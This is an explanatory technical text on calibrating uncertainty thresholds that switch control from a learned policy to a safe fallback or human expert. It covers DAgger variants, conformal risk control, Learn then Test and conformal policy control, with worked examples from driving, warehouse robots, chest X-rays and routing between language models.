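Starts outside the permitted set led to about twelve times as many collisions as starts inside it, so the threshold clearly separated safer starts from more dangerous ones. But even starts inside the set led to 0.607 collisions per 1,000 m, or one every 1.6 km, which is far too many for a real car. The test also had no fallback. The learner kept driving even if it left the set, so these figures do not show how safe a system would be if it handed over control at the threshold. Kelly and colleagues left that use to future work.

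Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car, which drove among simulated obstacles with a safety driver on board. Over roughly a kilometre, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. The researchers warn that the sample is small, and a policy that averages one collision per kilometre still has about a 37% chance of driving a kilometre without one. The figures also don't compare different thresholds.

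Kelly and colleagues also tested the threshold for the real car's policy by comparing the permitted set with the free road in 40 random arrangements of obstacles. Their threshold was close to the best value on every measure. In an example they plotted, a somewhat higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and a lower one excluded too much safe road. They note that free road only approximates safety, because a car on clear road can already be unable to avoid a crash.

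### Why the average does not bound risk

In the example with ten records, six of the takeovers happened at a doubt of 0.05 or less, so the rule would leave the learner in control in six of the ten states where the driver decided to step in. This is typical, since an average usually falls near the middle of the data. One extreme record can make it worse. If the last value were 0.58 instead of 0.08, the average would rise to 0.10, and the rule would leave the learner in control in nine of the ten states.

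The records also include the learner's doubt only at takeovers, not during uneventful driving, so they cannot show how often the rule would call the driver unnecessarily. They leave out any failure that the driver did not see coming. Because people take time to react, the doubt may have been recorded well after the danger began.

The formula doesn't contain a risk budget either, so a designer who can accept a 5% chance of failure gets the same threshold as one who can accept only 0.1%.

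### A quantile of known failures

A designer who has a collection of dangerous states can choose a threshold that nearly all of them exceed, instead of their average. Zhang does this for a learned policy that runs a local electricity network by controlling its generators, batteries, capacitor banks and transformers. The fallback is an optimisation program that looks for the cheapest settings within the network's limits at the current step. Zhang sets the threshold as follows:

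1. Set aside some states that played no part in training the policy.
2. From each state, compare the policy's long-run results with those of a reference policy that Zhang treats as optimal. Measure both the lost reward and the extra constraint cost, which is a penalty for exceeding the network's limits.
3. Call the state critical if either gap exceeds a tolerance.
4. Calculate the learned policy's doubt in every critical state.
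5. Set the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of the critical states have lower doubt. The fallback acts whenever doubt is at or above the threshold.

If 5% of 200 critical states are allowed to miss the fallback, the designer sorts the 200 doubt values and sets the threshold just above the tenth lowest. About ten critical states then do not trigger the fallback.

This method controls the fraction of critical states that the rule misses. The overall risk still depends on how common critical states are, and the method doesn't limit how often the fallback acts unnecessarily.

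Zhang tested the rule in a simulated low-voltage network, on episodes that had not been used to set the threshold.

| Critical states allowed to escape | Episodes in which the fallback acted | Extra constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The stricter setting removed slightly more of the extra cost but left less than a quarter of episodes entirely to the learner. If the fallback had instead taken over a random 75.8% of episodes and removed all the extra cost in each one, it would have removed about 75.8% of the total. Choosing episodes by doubt did better than that, but much of the benefit came from using the fallback so often.

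Doubt only moderately predicted which episodes would go badly. Its rank correlation with extra constraint cost was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. Some critical states probably have low doubt, so a threshold low enough to catch 90% of critical states will also catch many harmless ones.

Zhang took the critical states from artificial stress tests, such as surges in demand and sudden losses of solar power, and kept only those with gaps at least three times the tolerance. The chosen fraction therefore applies to severe problems of those kinds. It also describes only the recorded states, so a new set of critical states could have a higher miss rate. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows how to turn a similar quantile into a guarantee for new cases, provided they are exchangeable with the recorded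 ones.

### Budgets for the expert's time

Records of failures are often scarce, and the expert may have little time to help. A budget rule starts with a limit on how often the system may ask. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the user choose the fraction of steps at which the robot requests a takeover. The robot calculates two scores in each state:

- Novelty is the variance of the actions that an ensemble proposes.
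- Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task.

The method collects the scores from every state the robot has visited while in control. It sets each threshold so that the chosen fraction of those states score above it. With 10,000 visited states and a budget of 1%, 100 states lie above each threshold. The robot asks for help if either score exceeds its threshold.

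Hoque and colleagues tested a 1% budget on a simulated arm that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. Novelty triggered a takeover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. If no step is in both counts, the total is 1.94%, almost twice the budget. The total can exceed the budget because the method applies the full 1% to the novelty and risk scores separately.

The budget is also measured in requests rather than in the number of steps the human then controls. In an average successful training run, the human supplied 43.6 of 103.6 actions, so the learner supplied only about 58%.

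After training, Hoque and colleagues ran the policy with human help available. They compared the full method with two versions that used only one of the scores, again with a 1% budget. The middle two columns cover only successful runs.

| Score used | Requests per run | Human's share of actions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 1.35 | 20% | 20 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 1.39 | 8% | 18 of 20 |
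| Risk only | 0.33 | 2% | 12 of 20 |

All three versions had the same target, but their failure rates were 0%, 10% and 40%. Even the 0% result is weak evidence of safety, because a system with a true failure rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure.

Hoque and colleagues suggest that a user could set a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are available. This makes sense for managing staff, but a lower budget raises the thresholds. The robot would then keep control at night in some states where it would hand over control during the day, even though those states are no safer at night.

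### A budget for the expert's answers

The rule Firouzkouhi and colleagues published in December 2025 limits how many actions the expert has to supply for training. The learner controls the whole episode and the expert answers questions about selected states afterwards, so the rule does not prevent failures during the episode.

The rule selects states far from the expert's existing data, measured by the distance to the fifth-nearest expert state. Before training, the designer runs the initial policy, calculates this distance for every state it visits and sets the threshold so that a chosen fraction α of the distances exceed it. If later states were exchangeable with these, the expert would have to respond to at most about a fraction α of them.

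Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that this condition does not hold. Successive states in an episode depend on each other, and the policy changes after every episode. The expert's dataset also grows, so later states tend to be closer to it. They tried recalculating the threshold during training, but this largely kept the number of questions from falling as the policy improved.

They compared their rule with ThriftyDAgger on the three simulated robots. In this table, the actual rate is the number of queries as a percentage of those made by DAgger, which queries at every step.

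| Task | ThriftyDAgger's target | ThriftyDAgger's actual rate | New rule's α | New rule's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 10% | 9.8% | 93% | 3.4% |
| Pushing a cylinder | 40% | 64.5% | 93% | 28.3% |
| Hopping | 25% | 27.6% | 95% | 36.7% |

ThriftyDAgger came close to its target on two of the tasks. With the new rule, higher values of α generally led to more questions, so α was a useful setting to adjust. However, its value was a very poor prediction of the actual rate.

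The same number of questions to the expert can produce very different results. Firouzkouhi and colleagues ran ThriftyDAgger on the pushing task with different amounts of initial data. All five training runs reached at least 95% of the expert's average reward when they started with 1,000 expert states, but only one of five did when they started with 20,000. The expert answered about 1,290 questions per run in both cases.

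*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise says that thresholds control how often the expert intervenes and that their effectiveness depends on the accuracy of the underlying estimates. A budget can therefore limit the expert's workload, but the designer has to measure the failure rate separately.

### False alarms, missed failures and failures under the learner

Suppose a learner makes 1,000 runs, 40 of which would fail without help. An alarm triggers the fallback in 48 of the 960 runs that would succeed and misses 15 of the 40 that would fail. Assume the fallback rescues the other 25.

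| Rate | Calculation | Result | What controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among good runs | 48 / 960 | 5% | A quantile of scores from successful runs |
| Missed failures among bad runs | 15 / 40 | 37.5% | A quantile of scores from failed runs |
| Failures under the learner among all runs | 15 / 1,000 | 1.5% | Both the missed-failure rate and how often the learner would fail |
| Runs that the learner keeps | (912 + 15) / 1,000 | 92.7% | A budget for alarms |

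A chance constraint on the whole system limits the failure rate under the learner, which is 1.5% here. Someone who mistook the 5% false-alarm rate for the risk of failure would overestimate that risk in this case, but could underestimate it with another learner.

A threshold based only on successful runs, such as the time-varying band that Römer and colleagues place around the average successful run, can limit false alarms but not failures. In this example, the false-alarm rate would be 5% whether the alarm caught all 40 bad runs or none, so the rate of failures under the learner could be anywhere from 0% to 4%.

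*AutoIntervene* (2026) also uses only successful runs. It sets its thresholds at quantiles of scores from held-out expert demonstrations. Because the expert produced those demonstrations, even the false-alarm rate may differ when the learner is in control.

Luo and colleagues point out that a system can meet any limit on missed failures alone by always giving a warning, which is useless in practice. If every warning called the fallback, the learner would never complete a run.

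A designer who knows how often the learner fails can work out what share of failures the alarm may miss. The learner in this example fails in 4% of runs without help. If the designer wants failures while the learner is in control to make up at most 1% of all runs, the alarm can miss at most 25% of the failures. The designer can then set the threshold at the 25% quantile of scores from known failures.

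## Setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee

*Conformal risk control* starts from a risk budget and returns a rule that meets it. It uses *calibration data*, cases with known outcomes that were not used in training. Takeover records, quantiles of past failures and limits on the expert's time can also produce a threshold, but without guaranteeing that it meets a given risk budget. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) developed conformal risk control in *Conformal Risk Control* from conformal prediction, an older method that predicts a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability, instead of a single answer.

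### Count the failures and add one

Suppose that every case has a score, such as the learner's doubt, and that the learner acts when the score is below a threshold τ. Suppose also that the fallback never fails. The designer then sets τ as follows:

1. For each of n calibration cases, record the score and whether the learner's action would fail.
2. For a candidate value of τ, count the failures among cases that score below it.
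3. Add one to the count and divide by n + 1.
4. Repeat this for every candidate and keep the highest τ whose result is at most ε.

With 499 calibration cases and a risk budget of 2%, the count plus one can be at most 10, because 10/500 = 2%. The rule therefore allows up to nine calibration failures, and the threshold τ is the tenth-lowest score among the failures. If there are fewer than ten failures, the learner can act in every case.

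The designer has to know what the learner's action would have led to in every calibration case, including those the finished rule will send to the fallback. If the cases are labelled X-rays, the designer can check any diagnosis against the label. A robot usually has to try the action, so collecting its calibration data may cause some real failures.

The method also works when harm varies in size. The designer adds up the losses instead of counting failures, then adds the largest possible loss instead of adding one.

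### Where the guarantee comes from

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption.

If the designer knew the outcomes of all 500 cases (the 499 calibration cases and the next one), they could choose the highest threshold at which at most ten fail. This choice treats all 500 cases alike, so the next case is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that it is one of the failures is therefore at most 10/500, or 2%.

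In reality the designer doesn't know the next case's outcome, so the rule treats it as a failure by adding one to the count. A threshold with nine calibration failures can have at most ten among all 500 cases, so the real threshold is never higher than the imagined one. Lowering the threshold sends cases to a fallback that never fails, so it cannot add failures. The real rule's probability of failure is therefore also at most 2%. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, also explain the proof by comparing a threshold chosen with full knowledge to a real one that is at least as cautious.

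Adding one to the failure count matters most when the calibration sample is small. With 50 calibration cases and a 2% failure budget, the rule without the added one would allow one calibration failure, and the probability of failure on the next case could be as high as 2/51, or 3.9%. With the added one, the rule allows no calibration failures, and that probability is at most 1/51, just under 2%.

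The correction leaves little of the budget unused in larger samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least ε − 2/(n + 1) when the cases are independent, the losses lie between 0 and 1, and the scores have no ties. With 499 cases and ε = 2%, this lower bound is 1.6%, provided the learner alone would exceed the budget.

The proof doesn't require a good score either. Failures would stay within 2% even with a random score, but the learner would act no more often than if a coin toss decided when it could act. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) likewise notes that such methods control risk regardless of how well the original model fits. A better score lets the learner take more actions at the same risk.

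### An algorithm for two policies

Joshi and colleagues, who proved that the best rule is a threshold on the risk the fallback would remove, also give an algorithm for finding that threshold from data:

1. On separate training data, fit a model that predicts the probability of each possible outcome.
2. Use the model to estimate the failure probability of each available action. The fallback takes the action with the lowest estimate.
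3. Score each case by the estimated risk of the learner's action minus that of the fallback's.
4. As candidate thresholds, take every score in the calibration data, plus zero, at which the fallback always acts, and a value above all scores, at which the learner always acts.
5. For each candidate, count the calibration failures of the combined system, whichever policy acted. Add one and divide by n + 1.
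6. Keep the highest candidate whose result is at most ε. If there is none, use the fallback everywhere.

If the fallback never fails, the proof above applies and the bound holds for exchangeable cases at any sample size. When there are too few cases to let the policy act even with zero observed failures, the algorithm leaves every case to the fallback, which still meets the budget.

Joshi and colleagues also show that, with such a fallback and some further conditions, the learner's share approaches the best possible. Part of the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the rest depends on errors in the score. In a synthetic test with 200 calibration cases and an 18% budget, the original policy failed in 23.2% of cases. The algorithm reduced this to 17.5% and kept the original action in 89.6% of cases, compared with 91.4% for a rule based on the true probabilities.

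### When the fallback can fail

Suppose a cheap language model answers a query correctly and the expensive one gets it wrong. Lowering τ past that query's score then turns a success into a failure. The real threshold is still at least as cautious as the imagined one, but a more cautious threshold may be less safe, so the last step of the proof fails.

A search over many thresholds can settle on one that looks safe only by luck. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse an extreme example in which only the strictest threshold is safe. All the others have the same true failure rate, and their results on the calibration data are independent. Suppose that rate is 20%, the budget is 10% and there are 99 calibration cases. Each unsafe threshold passes about 0.27% of the time. With 100 unsafe thresholds, the chosen rule fails with a probability of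 about 4.7%, which is within the budget. With 1,000, the probability is about 18.6%.

For bounded losses and independent cases, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that with m candidate thresholds and n cases, the expected loss exceeds ε by at most order √(log m / n). For m = 100, their bound on the excess is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 points with 10,000. A nominal budget of 2% could therefore mean an actual risk of nearly 4%, even with 10,000 cases. They also construct distributions for which the excess is of this order, so the general rate for this selection method cannot be improved.

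A decision rule that switches between two policies is usually less erratic, because neighbouring thresholds treat only one case differently. Joshi and colleagues use this to get a smaller excess, of order log n / n. As the threshold rises past the cases one at a time, in order of score, each case moves from the fallback to the learner. The total number of failures goes up by one if only the learner fails on that case, goes down by one if only the fallback fails, and otherwise stays the same. If the fallback is in fact safer on high-scoring cases, the total tends to rise.

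The algorithm stops at the last point where the total is within the budget. Removing one case from the data changes the total by at most one, and the total's upward drift soon offsets this, so the stopping point moves by only about log n places on average. Only the cases between the old and new stopping points are treated differently, which limits the extra risk to about log n / n.

This argument depends on several conditions:

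- The cases are independent and come from the same distribution, and their scores have no ties.
- The fallback alone fails less often than ε, and the learner alone fails more often.
- At every score above zero, switching to the fallback reduces risk on average. The reduction may shrink as the score approaches zero, but not too fast.

log n / n falls quickly, from 0.0069 at 1,000 cases to 0.0009 at 10,000. However, Joshi and colleagues multiply it by 48/λ², where λ is a lower limit on the average benefit of switching after setting aside a small fraction of the lowest-scoring cases. Even if the fallback reduced the risk by ten percentage points in nearly every case, λ would be only 0.1 and the multiplier 4,800. The bound would then be meaningless at 10,000 cases, and limiting the excess to one percentage point would take about 7.6 million. The theorem shows how fast the excess shrinks, but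 it does not give a useful safety margin for a real sample.

The actual excess over the failure budget can be much smaller. In the synthetic test, which used only 200 calibration cases, the algorithm failed about 18.6% of the time against a budget of 18% when no action was free of failures.

A designer who wants a firmer bound can count a case as a failure if it fails at the current threshold or at any stricter one, as Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest. The count then never rises as the threshold falls, so the proof works again. The drawback is that, with two policies, every case the fallback would get wrong counts as a failure, even if the learner acts and succeeds.

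The theorem also requires the most cautious setting to stay within the limit in every case, a condition *NL2RCtrl* (2026) also states when applying the method to controllers. An imperfect fallback can't satisfy this. The failure probability can then exceed the limit, by at most the probability that the fallback alone would exceed the budget on the calibration cases and the next case together. This excess is tiny if the fallback fails much less often than ε and the sample is large.

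Prinster and colleagues instead search in the opposite direction, starting from the most cautious setting and stopping before the first one that exceeds the budget. This prevents a lucky result further along from leading the search past an unsafe region. Their guarantee requires, among other conditions, that replacing one calibration case has little effect on the result.

### Results on X-rays and language models

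Joshi and colleagues tested the algorithm on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible actions: no action, antibiotics, quarantine or additional testing. A table assigned each pair of diagnosis and action a harm from 0 to 10. The original policy took the set of plausible diagnoses from an image classifier and chose the action with the lowest worst-case harm across that set.

When failure meant a harm of at least 7, additional testing could never fail, because its harm was at most 6. The original policy failed in 4% of cases. With a failure budget of 2%, the algorithm changed the action in 6% of cases and reduced failures to 2%. Choosing cases at random would have required sending about half of them for additional testing to achieve the same reduction. The algorithm raised average harm from 0.53 to 0.63, compared with 3.42 if everyone had additional testing. With a budget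 of 5%, the original policy was already safe enough, so the algorithm left it unchanged.

Under stricter definitions of failure, no action was always safe. Joshi and colleagues then used the action with the lowest estimated risk as the fallback and compared the algorithm with random mixing, which chooses between the two policies without using the score.

They also tested choosing between two language models on multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-4B answered quickly, while the much larger Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering. They used 5,000 calibration questions and averaged each result over 20 random splits of the data. The failure rate in this table for the small model alone is calculated from the random-mixing results.

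| Task | Risk budget | Learner alone | Fallback alone | Switched by the algorithm | Switched by random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, failure means a harm of 4 or more | 10% | 18% | 6% | 9% | 22% |
| X-rays, failure means a harm of 3 or more | 10% | 19% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| X-rays, failure means a harm of 2 or more | 10% | 24% | 7% | 16% | 19% |
| Language models | 25% | 41% | 23.4% | 78% | 91% |
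| Language models | 30% | 41% | 23.4% | 48% | 63% |
| Language models | 35% | 41% | 23.4% | 25% | 36% |

The failure rate matched the budget to the nearest percentage point in every row. With the 30% budget, the algorithm sent 48% of questions to the larger model, compared with 63% under random mixing, and used 19% less computation. The score used the internal activity of both models, so the larger one had to at least partly process every question.

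The guarantee for an imperfect fallback may not apply to the language-model test. Joshi and colleagues say they did not verify its conditions there, and they set the score to zero whenever the larger model seemed no better, which can create the ties that the theorem excludes. The results are good evidence that the score found the right cases to switch, but averages over 20 splits don't show how far a single calibration set can miss the budget.

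### A bound for the calibration set in hand

Conformal risk control averages over the chance in both which calibration cases the designer collected and which case comes next. In use, the calibration set stays fixed, so if it produced a threshold that is too high, every later case carries the extra risk.

Suppose the learner alone fails in 5% of cases and the scores have no ties. With 499 calibration cases and a 2% budget, the average failure rate over all possible calibration sets is exactly 2%. But about 46% of those sets produce a rule with a true failure rate above 2%, and about 7% produce one above 3%.

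Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar variation in a test on gut images, where the aim was to miss, on average, at most 10% of each polyp's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, although some of the spread came from measuring each result on only 781 test images.

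*Learn then Test* limits the chance of getting a bad calibration set. The designer chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, and at least 95% of calibration sets then produce a rule whose true failure rate is within ε. For a single threshold, the test is simple:

1. Count the failures of the combined system on the calibration cases.
2. Calculate the probability of seeing that few failures, or fewer, if the true failure rate were exactly ε. For independent cases, this comes from the binomial distribution.
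3. Approve the threshold if the probability is at most 5%.

If the true failure rate were 2%, the full budget, the probability of four or fewer failures in 499 cases would be about 3%, so a threshold with four failures passes. The probability of five or fewer would be about 7%, so a threshold with five fails. The designer can allow at most four calibration failures, whereas conformal risk control allows nine.

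Testing more thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the thresholds. With 100 candidates, each is allowed only 0.05%, so a threshold passes only if it has at most one failure in the 499 cases.

Fixed-sequence testing can check several thresholds without lowering the significance level for each test. Before looking at the calibration data, the designer lists the thresholds from strictest to most permissive. The designer then tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if it approves the first unsafe one on the list, which happens at most 5% of the time. The designer can then use any approved threshold, including the one that gives the learner the largest share of decisions.

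This guarantee holds even if failures don't rise steadily with the threshold, so it also works with an imperfect fallback. If the fallback alone is too unreliable to pass the test, the procedure returns no threshold.

Conformal risk control can also limit the conditional failure rate, which counts only the cases in which the learner acts. This rate can rise as the threshold falls, even with a perfect fallback. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a guarantee for this rate averaged over calibration sets. For a budget ε below 50%, the average rate can exceed ε by up to 2(1 − ε)K/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases and K is the average, over calibration sets, of the largest number of places the threshold moves when the designer removes one case. If K were 5, a 1% budget with 999 cases could mean an average rate of almost 2%. Angelopoulos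 expects K to be small when the score ranks cases well, and suggests estimating it by resampling the data.

### How much data a budget needs

Conformal risk control adds one to the failure count, so even a sample of n cases with no failures gives a bound of 1/(n + 1). For this bound to be at most ε, n must be at least 1/ε − 1. A guarantee with 95% confidence takes roughly 3/ε cases, because if the true failure rate were ε, the probability of seeing no failures, (1 − ε)^n, would have to be at most 5%.

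| Risk budget | Minimum for a bound on average over calibration sets | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

These minimums apply only if there are no calibration failures at the chosen threshold. Allowing more failures requires more cases. With a budget of 1% and 95% confidence, one failure requires 473 cases and two require 628.

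Small calibration samples mainly reduce the share of cases the learner handles. With 99 cases, a 1% budget and a fallback that never fails, the threshold is the lowest score of any failure. If the learner made one confident mistake in the calibration data, the rule may send nearly every case to the fallback.

These sample sizes apply to a joint bound on the failures of the whole system. For a conditional bound, only the cases the learner handles count, so a learner that handles half the cases would need about 600 calibration cases to get 299 that count.

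### Groups and individual states

Both methods give *marginal* guarantees, which hold on average over all cases. Suppose 90% of X-rays come from one hospital and 10% from another, with failure rates of 1% and 11%. The overall rate is 0.9% + 1.1% = 2%, so the system meets a 2% budget even though the second hospital's failure rate is more than five times that budget. Raising the confidence level in *Learn then Test* doesn't help, because the failure rate it bounds is still an average over all cases.

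A *group-wise* guarantee limits the failure rate within each named group. If every case belongs to exactly one group, the designer can calibrate a separate threshold for each, but each group then needs enough data of its own. With a 1% failure budget, getting the required 99 cases from a group that makes up 5% of the data takes about 1,980 cases in total, and getting 299 takes about 5,980. For the bounds on ten groups to all hold with 95% confidence, each group needs 528 cases without a failure.

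Setting a separate threshold for each group doesn't work directly when groups overlap, because several thresholds could apply to the same person. Angelopoulos extends the theory to methods with several adjustable numbers, and uses the extension to correct predictions of reoffending across overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

A *state-wise* guarantee would limit the failure probability in every state. Calibration data alone can't provide this when observations are as varied as camera images, because the same state almost never occurs twice. Suppose the learner always fails in one kind of state that makes up 0.1% of cases. A set of 499 calibration cases has a 61% chance of containing none of these states, and the overall bound of 2% can hold even if the rule always lets the learner act in them. To rule out such a fault, the designer needs either a reliable model of how the system fails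 or a further assumption, for example that similar states have similar risks.

A state-wise limit would also reduce the share of cases the learner handles. In the bin-picking example, a limit of 0.4% on every item left the learner only the boxes.

### Steps are not separate cases

Steps from the same episode are not exchangeable with a step from a new episode, because they share the same weather, sensors and starting position, and an early mistake affects everything after it. The 600 steps in a minute of driving therefore provide less calibration data than 600 steps from separate episodes would.

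For example, suppose a camera is misaligned in 10% of episodes, and the learner fails at every step of those episodes and at no others. The designer records 500 steps from five episodes of 100 steps each. There is a 59% chance that none of the five has the fault, in which case the data contain no failures. Both methods then let the learner act everywhere under a 2% budget, although the true failure rate is 10%. Averaged over calibration sets, the failure rate is at least 5.9%, so even the weaker guarantee does not hold. If the designer instead took one random step from each of 500 episodes, about 50 of them would be failures.

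When the failure budget is per episode, each calibration case should be a whole episode. A 1% budget then requires at least 99 episodes for a bound on average, or 299 without a failure for 95% confidence. Calibrating on individual steps would take far more data, because dividing the 1% equally among 600 steps leaves about 0.0017% for each. That requires at least 59,999 independent steps for a bound on average, or about 180,000 without a failure for 95% confidence.

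Suppose that the fallback can always rescue an episode once it takes over, and that it keeps control until the end. The designer can then let the learner complete each calibration episode alone and record the highest score reached before any failure. An episode counts as a failure at threshold τ if the learner failed and the recorded score is below τ. The designer counts these episodes, adds one and divides by n + 1 as before. If the rule can hand control back to the learner, these recordings are not enough, because the learner may resume from states it would never have reached alone.

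## Keeping the threshold valid when the policy or the world changes

A calibrated threshold is valid for cases like those in the calibration data, but new cases can stop resembling them soon after the rule goes into use. A higher threshold lets the learner act in more states, and its actions lead to states that the calibration data barely cover. Retraining the learner changes its actions again. The world can also change while the policy stays fixed, for example when the weather worsens or the expert starts doing the task differently.

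Suppose a warehouse robot takes a corner at one of three speeds, and a failure is a spilled load.

| Speed | Risk of a spill | How often the old policy chooses it | How often the retrained policy chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Medium | 2% | 15% | 30% |
| Fast | 10% | 5% | 60% |

The old policy spills 0.8% of loads and the retrained policy spills 6.6%, although each speed is as risky as before. If the old policy behaves as before but someone polishes the floor, doubling the risk at every speed, its failure rate rises to 1.6%.

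A change in the policy and a change in the world need different remedies. Prinster and colleagues point out that a system's designer may not know how the world will respond to an action, but can know exactly how often each policy would choose it. The designer can therefore correct old data for a new policy. The designer has no similar knowledge about a change in the world, such as the polished floor, and can detect it only from new outcomes.

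### Reweighting data from a safe policy

Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, starts with a safe policy that already meets the risk budget (the fallback) and a new policy that performs better but may be dangerous (the learner). It aims to move as far towards the new policy as the budget allows, using only records of the safe policy in action.

The *likelihood ratio* of an action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one. In the warehouse it is 0.125 for slow turns, 2 for medium turns and 12 for fast turns. Multiplying each recorded failure by its ratio gives an estimate of the new policy's risk:

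failure rate of the new policy = average over the safe policy's cases of (ratio × failure)

Medium turns contribute 15% × 2 × 2% = 0.6% and fast turns contribute 5% × 12 × 10% = 6%, which gives the correct total of 6.6%.

The estimate depends heavily on a few records when the new policy often takes actions that the safe policy rarely took. In 1,000 records of the old robot, only about 50 are fast turns, and about five of those end in a spill. Each fast turn counts twelve times, so one more spill among them raises the estimated failure rate by 1.2 percentage points.

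Picking the boldest candidate policy that appears to meet the budget favours policies whose risk was underestimated by chance, the same bias that arises when searching over many thresholds.

### A cap on the change

Conformal policy control builds its candidates from the two policies with a single number, the cap β. For each action it takes the smaller of two values, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

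capped probability ∝ min(new probability, β × safe probability)

With β = 2, the slow turn keeps its new probability of 10% and the medium turn keeps 30%, but the fast turn falls from 60% to 2 × 5% = 10%. These add up to 50%, so rescaling doubles them to 20%, 60% and 20%.

The result is the safe policy at or below the lowest ratio, 0.125, and the new policy at or above the highest ratio, 12. Ratios in between give a gradual transition.

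To choose β, the designer needs calibration data from the safe policy and a list of candidate caps. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with the lowest cap.
2. Weight each calibration case by the probability of its action under the capped policy, divided by its probability under the safe policy.
3. Add one imaginary case that fails and has the largest weight any action could have.
4. Divide the weight of the failures by the total weight.
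5. If the result is within the budget, move to the next cap. Otherwise stop and use the previous one.

The imaginary failure replaces the extra failure that conformal risk control adds to its count.

Suppose the budget is 4% and the designer has 1,000 records. The 800 slow turns include no spills, the 150 medium turns include three and the 50 fast turns include five. At β = 2, each slow turn has a weight of 0.25 and each medium or fast turn has a weight of 4. The eight spills have a total weight of 32 and the imaginary spill adds 4, so the estimate is 36/1,004, or 3.6%.

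| Cap β | Slow | Medium | Fast | True risk | Estimate from 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 13% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 2.5 | 19% | 57% | 24% | 3.5% | 3.98% |
| 3 | 18% | 55% | 27% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| 12 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 6.6% | 7.7% |

The search stops at 3 and returns 2.5. The robot now takes about a quarter of its corners fast, up from one in twenty, with a true risk of 3.5%. A designer who knew the true risks could have set the cap at 3.33. With only 100 records in the same proportions, the highest cap within the budget would be 2, even if none of those turns had ended in a spill.

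### Acting on the capped policy

Rescaling three probabilities is easy, but a language model can produce far too many different answers to add up. *Rejection sampling* avoids the calculation:

1. Draw an action from the new policy.
2. Accept it with probability β × (safe probability / new probability), or always if that number is above 1.
3. If the action is not accepted, draw again.

With β = 2.5, the robot accepts every slow or medium proposal but only 21% of the fast ones, and it needs 1.9 draws per turn on average. When the cap is low, it is more efficient to draw from the safe policy and adjust the acceptance rule to match. The designer can change the risk budget later by recalibrating β, without retraining either policy.

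Under an on-off rule, one of the policies instead chooses the action freely in each state. If all corners look alike, the new policy's 6.6% risk exceeds the 4% budget at every corner, so an on-off rule that doesn't randomize always leaves the old policy in control.

A random switch could give the new policy 55% of the turns and use the whole 4% risk budget. The robot would then take 41% of corners slowly, 23% at medium speed and 35% fast. A cap of 3.33 has the same risk, but the shares are 18%, 53% and 29%. The cap allows fewer fast turns and more medium ones, so it saves more time overall unless a fast turn saves more than five times as much as a medium one.

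But the cap depends on how unusual an action is under the safe policy, not directly on how dangerous it is. If the new policy favours two rare manoeuvres with the same likelihood ratio, one harmless and one dangerous, the cap reduces both equally. A threshold on risk could separate them, given a good risk score. The learner's share also no longer has a simple interpretation under a cap, because each action comes from a blend of the two policies.

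### Conditions for the guarantee

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

ε + max(ε, B − ε) × s

Here B is the largest possible loss, and s is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. With a budget of 4%, B = 1 and s = 1%, the bound is about 5%. The cap can be sensitive to rare actions. If one of the robot's five failed fast turns had succeeded, the highest permitted cap would have risen from about 2.5 to 3.4.

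The theorem assumes exact weights, which in later rounds require summing over every possible order of the data. Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all past cases as draws from one mixture of the earlier policies, and they estimate the largest weight from a sample. The proof therefore does not fully cover the algorithm they run.

The designer must also calculate the probability of an action under both policies, and any action that is possible under one must be possible under the other. A language model provides these probabilities, but a human expert or a network that outputs a single steering angle does not. The designer can estimate the ratios between the two policies' probabilities from data, but Prinster and colleagues warn that estimation errors invalidate the guarantee.

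The distribution of situations that the policy faces must stay the same. This assumption is reasonable for medical questions from a stable group of patients, but it fails for a car even if the roads and weather never change, because the policy's own actions determine where the car goes next. A designer could treat a whole episode as one action, but its likelihood ratio would then be the product of the ratios at every step. A ratio of 1.1 per step grows to about 13,800 over 100 steps, so a cap on the episode's ratio would leave little room to improve the policy.

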